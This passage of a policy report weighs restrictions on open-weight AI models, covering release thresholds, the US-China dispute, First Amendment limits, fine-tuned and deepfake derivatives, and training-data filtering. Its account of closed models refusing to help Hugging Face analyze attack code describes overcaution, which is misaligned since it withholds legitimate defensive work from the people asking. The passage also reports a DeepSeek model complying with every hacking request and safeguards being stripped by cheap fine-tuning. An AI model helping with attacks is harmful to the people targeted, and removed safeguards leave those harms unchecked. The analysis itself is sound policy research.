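The premise about available models holds only if the comparison is fair. Anthropic used a version of the marginal-risk argument in June, when it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the government was worried about. That comparison was fair because both companies host their models and can switch them off. It would not justify publishing the weights of a model as good as GPT-5.5. Hosted models also refuse harmful requests more often. In arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, CNAS (2026) cites a finding by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking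 and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all.

Models with the same test scores can also differ in ease of use, since many more people can run a laptop-sized model than one that needs a rack of servers. The other two premises are mostly right.

### The level keeps rising

Even if every premise is true, the argument only covers models no more dangerous than the best one already published, because that model sets the level of danger. If that level is 40 on the invented scale, the argument covers a release at 38 but not one at 60.

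A regulator might allow small increases. Suppose a release passes if it scores no more than e points above the best model already published. After n releases the level can be as high as

M(start) + n × e

This test has no upper limit, so all twenty of the one-point steps from 40 to 60 in the earlier example would pass. Two companies could alternate steps, each using the other's latest model as its baseline. Measurement errors also add up. If developers test their own models and miss one point of danger at each step, the level reaches 80 instead of 60.

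Fixing the baseline at today's level solves this, because no release could then score above 41, however many there were. But a fixed limit applies only to developers under the regulator's authority. If American companies could not exceed 41 and a Chinese company published a model at 60, the United States would still forbid an American release at 55, even though it would add almost nothing to the danger. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open-weight models would cede leadership in them to other countries. The case for a fixed limit therefore depends on whether all the main countries that publish models would adopt it.

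Without such an agreement, holding back a model still delays the danger. If another company would publish an equally capable model four months later, a release today brings the danger forward by four months. The delay is more useful if defenders use it. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. The model had found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old ones in other widely used software. According to a joint report by two committees of the House of Representatives (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)), an American AI developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. R Street thinks the barrier did not hold for long, but five months is enough time to fix many of the flaws if the people who run the software install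 the updates.

There is also a case for waiting before each release, since a developer can publish a hosted model later but can't take back a published one. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × p × H > b × t

Hosting a model for t months before publishing its weights is worthwhile if p × q × H is greater than b × t. Here p is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has found yet, q is the chance that hosting it for t months would reveal that ability, H is the extra harm from publishing such a model, and b is the monthly benefit of having the weights public. Suppose p is 5%, H is 2,000 units of harm, b is 10 units and t is six months. Waiting then gives up 60 units of benefit and prevents an expected 100 × q units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 60%. If another company is about to publish something just as dangerous, H is small and waiting is rarely worthwhile.

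*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment. One way to do this would be to host a model for some months before publishing its weights. This gives the developer a chance to find problems before the last tier, the only one that cannot be reversed.

### How far behind are the open models?

If open-weight models trail closed ones by a long way, defenders have more time to prepare, and a closed model's abilities stay under its developer's control for longer. The best overall estimate of the lag is Epoch AI's figure for this year, about four months. This is slightly longer than its October 2025 estimate of about three months.

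The five-month gap between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model is a rough estimate that covers only one ability. The House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees reported that users can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

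In some narrow areas there has been no delay. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day it overtook Fable 5 on a popular ranking of how well models write the visible parts of websites, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). No Chinese model had done that before. But a ranking of one kind of programming is weak evidence about general ability, and even weaker about dangerous abilities.

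All of these delays are measured from when a company announces or releases its closed model. The company has usually had the model for a while by then, so the delay from when the ability first existed is longer. If companies hold back their best models for longer, open models will look closer to the frontier than they are.

The delay may soon grow. Moonshot estimates that the time between its major releases could double because of US limits on chips and companies' defenses against distillation, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Kimi K4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may slip to 2027. If a company's new models are three months behind the frontier at release, its best model is five months behind on average when it releases every four months, and seven months behind when it releases every eight. A slowdown at one company matters less if others release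 models in between, but the restrictions affect most Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the pressure as a threat to methods these developers have long relied on.

### The dispute after Kimi K3

Kimi K3 started a political argument in Washington within days. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build it, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

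The Trump administration was already looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them outright. According to Axios reporting in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), it considered cybersecurity warnings, limits on government purchases, and making hosting companies liable for harm. The Commerce Department had also looked into adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that companies may not supply with American technology without a license.

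The Entity List restricts what people send to a company, not what they download from it, so the same article overstates the effect of listing when it describes it as a way to block American access to the companies' models. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

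Industry responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies signed it, and OpenAI joined a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The signatories opposed a ban on open weights but conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them. They also argued that distillation is a normal technique and that the law should treat theft separately.

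Many of the signatories make money from open-weight models, by hosting them or selling the chips and servers to run them. OpenAI's signature is better evidence that the case is not purely self-interested, because cheap open-weight models compete with the hosted models it sells.

The House committees that reported on 20 November compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Models could be harder to remove because companies adapt and rename them. One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

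The administration has so far done much less than it has considered. On the day of the House report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, described a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. Officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese developer over its open-weight models, and no ban had followed by early December. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defenses against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American alternatives.

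### New releases, hosting and use

These options act at different points in a model's life.

| Option | Acts on | Reaches models already published? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License before publishing weights | New releases | No | Not in force in the United States |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | New releases, indirectly | Barely | In force, and tighter since November |
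| Entity List | New releases, indirectly | Barely | Zhipu listed, DeepSeek not |
| Liability for hosts | Hosting | Yes, on commercial services | Not in force |
| Limits on government purchases | Use by the government | Yes | Partial |
| Cybersecurity warnings | Use | Yes, if users listen | Joint advisory from three US agencies in September |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Use | Yes | Under discussion |

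Limits on chips do little to restrict the use of published models because anyone with a few suitable chips can run most of them. The largest models are an exception. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 18 of them, which would cost more than $500,000 to buy or $36 an hour to rent at $2 each. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will pay a company that hosts it, so a rule on hosts could cover most legitimate use. But an attacker could still rent the chips and run a private copy.

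A rule on hosts would affect some companies that use Alibaba's Qwen models but not others. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States, so the rule would affect it. Thomson Reuters runs its retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own systems, so only a rule on use could cover it.

The options also address different fears. One is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology, or that the models will behave in ways their users don't notice. Rules on hosting and use deal with this fairly well, since most companies obey the law and a company can switch models, even if it takes months. The other is that criminals or hostile governments will use the models for attacks. Domestic rules do almost nothing about that. The House committees cite the hacking of several large South Korean banks in late September and early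 October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on using DeepSeek would not have affected the attacker.

Only slowing new releases can limit what attackers will be able to do later, and even stopping them completely would leave attackers with today's best open-weight model.

### The constitutional objection

A law requiring American developers to get a license before publishing weights would almost certainly face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models, a question that US courts might decide first.

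The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when US export rules required a license to publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program's source code. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission to speak. The court withdrew that ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

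Weights are less like speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while a training run sets billions of weights that nobody reads. The judges in Bernstein's case said they were not treating all software as expression. Courts can also restrict code for what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online.

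The government could argue that a license for dangerous weights is likewise aimed at what they do. Developers could reply that *Corley* concerned one program that a judge had already examined, whereas a license system would make every developer above some threshold get permission before publishing. They could also argue that researchers publish weights so that others can study and check their work. The government's position would probably be stronger if it required a license only for models that had failed a specific test, for example by building working cyberattacks, than if it required one for every model above a training compute threshold.

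Z.ai cannot claim First Amendment rights for what it publishes in Beijing, but Americans have some right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. Congress has also barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block imports of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that limit in 2020 when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether weights count as informational materials is an open question.

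In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok, mainly because of the data the Chinese-owned app collected on Americans. That reasoning would support restrictions on a chatbot that runs in China. It applies poorly to a downloaded model, because a company can run one on its own computers without sending data to China.

The objection is therefore strongest against licenses for new releases. It is much weaker against limits on government purchases, since the government can generally choose which software it buys.

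### China's position

China's developers publish most of the open-weight models in this dispute, so a decision in Beijing could change the flow of new releases more than anything Washington is considering. Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 came out. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with a ban on public release as one option (CNAS 2026).

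On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft export control list that included 23 AI technologies. The list would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the list would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the emerging policy as three tiers, in which developers could release some models freely, would need a security review for others and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

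CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) interprets the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models, which would affect countries that want their own AI. Singapore built its national model on Qwen, and Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think builds on it too. If China stopped publishing weights, these countries could keep the models they had downloaded and continue adapting them. But they would not get the next version, and their models would gradually fall behind unless they found another supplier.

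The draft exempts technology that is already public through open source or published papers, including every model that Chinese companies have released. Beijing gives up little by exempting these models because it couldn't recall them anyway. The draft's treatment of new models is less clear. If publishing a model counts as exporting it, the draft restricts new releases. But if publication itself makes a model exempt, companies can avoid the control by publishing, as American developers could have done under ECCN 4E091. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 while the draft was still open for comment.

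China's draft would leave some digital services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A foreign customer could therefore keep using a hosted Chinese model even if the developer could not hand over its technology. The June US order did roughly the opposite, cutting off foreign users of hosted models while US rules left published weights alone. The Chinese approach makes more sense if the aim is to avoid irreversible mistakes, since a government can still cut off a hosted service later.

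## Fine-tuned derivatives of released models

People usually modify a published model by retraining it, shrinking it or combining it with other models, then publish the results for others to modify further. Hardly any of these derivatives triggers a legal duty, because modifying a model takes very little computation compared with training one.

### How one release becomes a family

The main kinds of derivative are fine-tunes, adapters, compressed copies and merges. A fine-tune is the original model after further training. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes the original model's behavior and does not work without that model. A compressed copy stores each weight in fewer bits, so a model with 32 billion parameters can take up 16 gigabytes instead of 64 and fit on a gaming chip. A merge combines the weights of several models into a single model.

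IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family of derivatives. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 146 over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. The other 128 all descend from two of those 18.

The study covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the model they started from, and the study used these tags to draw family trees. Most families are wide and shallow, but a few reach nearly 40 generations. Among 191,072 fine-tunes with a recorded parent, about 21% are fine-tunes of fine-tunes, and about 6% go back at least one generation further. Real families are larger than these trees because many uploaders don't name a parent.

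Laufer and colleagues also compared the licenses of parents and their derivatives. The licenses differed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs, and most of the changes were from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. Google's license for its Gemma models, for example, forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the license. Gemma derivatives that carry a different license most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. A new label probably doesn't cancel Google's terms, but people who download the derivative may never learn about them.

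Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. On average, a parent model's description is about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions labeled as automatically generated.

### Which models people build on

Alibaba's Qwen has become the most common starting point for new derivatives. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that its share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own computers.

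The totals depend on what counts as a derivative. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google's models, and its figure for Meta's works out to about 58,000. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen that month was more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). By Hugging Face's count, people add about 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

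Most derivatives get little use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that 2,875 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for almost half of all downloads. Some of the most popular uploaders are intermediaries. The group lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers, received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own uploads.

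Modified copies make released models useful to more people. Qwen's developers published only 54 of the 28,531 compressed copies of Qwen models in one common format, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Other people made the rest, and far fewer people could run the models at home without those copies. Governments can fine-tune an open-weight model on local data and run it on domestic hardware, and small companies can adapt one to their work for much less than it would cost to train their own. Hugging Face's staff also used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 to defend against an attack in July 2026, after leading closed models refused to analyze the attack code.

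### Deepfake models of real people

Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into a model. Other harmful derivatives add an ability the original lacked, such as producing convincing pictures of a particular person.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 variants, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were adapters. Uploaders could make an adapter from a small set of photos in as little as 15 minutes on a consumer graphics chip.

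The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux families of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Some of the women were film stars, but one person with a model on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use.

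New base models made the problem worse. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. A rule on releases could have slowed the growth, but regulators would have had to judge Flux dangerous before anyone had made adapters for it. Stable Diffusion, public since 2022, would still have been available.

The counts rely partly on uploaders' own tags and leave out privately shared models. The researchers chose not to generate any images, so they can't say how often people used the variants for sexual content.

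### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its provider and has the legal duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The new provider's duties, such as documenting training data, usually cover only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties as well.

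If a modifier can't find out how much compute the original model took to train, a fixed threshold applies instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original that posed systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP.

Nearly all derivatives fall far below these thresholds. The table assumes six operations per parameter per token for the two language models and uses Alibaba's figure of 18 trillion tokens for the original training of Qwen 32B.

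| Modification | Compute used | EU line | Times below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image adapter, 15 minutes on a top gaming chip | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (original unknown) | 240,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,200 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek's R1 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,500 |

A billion tokens is roughly the text of 7,500 books, so the second row is already a large fine-tuning job. The last row is the most worrying because that small amount of training made the model much more capable. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, that training would cost about $1,100, and reaching the EU threshold would cost about $1.6 million.

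The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters this year build on Chinese models, and a company that trains such a model much further might well reach the rule's threshold of a third of the original compute. The rule suits these cases because the company can afford to comply and the result may be substantially a new model.

The rule is less suited to long chains of derivatives, since it applies to each modification separately. If 40 developers in a row each add 1% of the original compute, the last model has had 40% more training compute than the first, but no developer has exceeded the threshold.

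In the three American states with frontier laws, a model's original developer must produce a new release report for a substantially modified version. A startup that releases the same modification has no such duty, because it has not used, and does not plan to use, enough compute of its own to cross the threshold.

Other laws apply to a modifier who falls below every compute threshold. In the EU, a company that turns a small fine-tune into a hiring tool must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, however little compute it used. The Act's new ban on AI for making sexual deepfakes without consent also has no compute threshold. Neither provision helps much when the modifier is anonymous or lives outside the EU.

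### Duties on modifiers

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold enough to cover ordinary fine-tuning, but the paperwork would be enormous. If a regulator spent one hour on each new Qwen derivative, it would need about 35 full-time reviewers for that family alone. If each of the 151,448 existing Qwen derivatives needed one day of work from its maker, the total would be nearly 700 working years. Most of that effort would go into models that almost nobody uses. Large companies could handle the work, but many hobbyists and students would probably stop publishing models or publish them anonymously. The license changes also suggest that compliance would be poor, since many modifiers don't keep even the original model's terms.

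According to Ansari, Williams and colleagues argue that regulators should first issue voluntary guidance for developers who modify released models and place duties on the original developer, and only later regulate the modifiers directly. That order makes sense for most derivatives, but it leaves the makers of deepfake models without direct regulation for too long.

A duty could instead depend on how many people use a derivative. A rule for the few thousand most downloaded models would cover about half of all downloads on Hugging Face and exempt nearly every hobbyist. But it would miss the deepfake variants on Civitai, which averaged only about 430 downloads each. For harms like this, banning the purpose is better than setting a threshold for compute or popularity, because a model named after a real woman and advertised with sexual tags is easy to recognize without measuring either.

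### Removal by hosting sites

A few sites distribute most derivatives, so a regulator can deal with the sites instead of tens of thousands of uploaders. Requiring the sites to remove harmful models would be a stock rule, covering old uploads as well as new ones.

When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, but it seemed to act mostly on complaints. Civitai banned suggestive images of real people but not the models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing innocent example pictures.

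In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is roughly a seventh of the number in the study, so the ban probably made these models much harder to find. But it could not remove copies already downloaded, and its effect depended on other sites enforcing similar rules.

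Sites can get better results by acting against heavy uploaders. Of the 2,804 accounts that had posted "Celebrity" models on Civitai, 1,397 had posted just one. The other half had posted 96% of the models, and one account had posted 975. Closing the busiest accounts would stop many future uploads, though some users would open new accounts.

A complaints process that takes two months would miss most downloads of an open model, because Hugging Face reports that interest usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Checking models at upload avoids this delay. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models there for realistic images of children. Such checks work for clearly illegal content, but they are harder for a general language model without safeguards, because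 the file looks like any other and security researchers have legitimate uses for it.

### Changes before release

A developer can also change the original model so that every derivative inherits the protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing dangerous material from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One got the full text, and the others got versions without documents related to biological threats. The researchers flagged documents by keyword, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed some of them to keep harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

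The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set of questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a second format that hid the choices.

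The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on general tests. Most of this gap in biology remained after further training on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. That was more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand, but only about 0.06% of the original training, or a six-hundredth of the amount that would cross the EU's one-third threshold.

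Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid one of the best existing safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. A hobbyist who adapts a filtered model for an innocent purpose is therefore much less likely to weaken its protection by accident.

The study's filtered models could still answer the biology questions when given the relevant text, so a search tool could make up for some of what they had not learned. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search could find the same text without the model, but this argument is weaker if the model understands the text better than the person does. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text. The study also tested only small models, which were well behind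 the best of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology it did learn.

Filtering also hinders legitimate users, because vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. The developer of a hosted model could give trusted users a database of the missing material, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over access.

Filtering training data works best against abilities that depend on a large body of specialized knowledge, which is hard to restore. It would do little about deepfake adapters, since an uploader needs only a few photos to teach an image model a new face. A developer could filter out sexual images, but Hawkins and colleagues expect this to have limited effect because fine-tuning is easy.

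Finally, developers can filter training data only for models they have not yet trained. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge can use an unfiltered model that is already public. Filtering therefore becomes valuable only once filtered models are much more capable than the best unfiltered model people have already downloaded, and a single unfiltered release at the new level would undo the protection.
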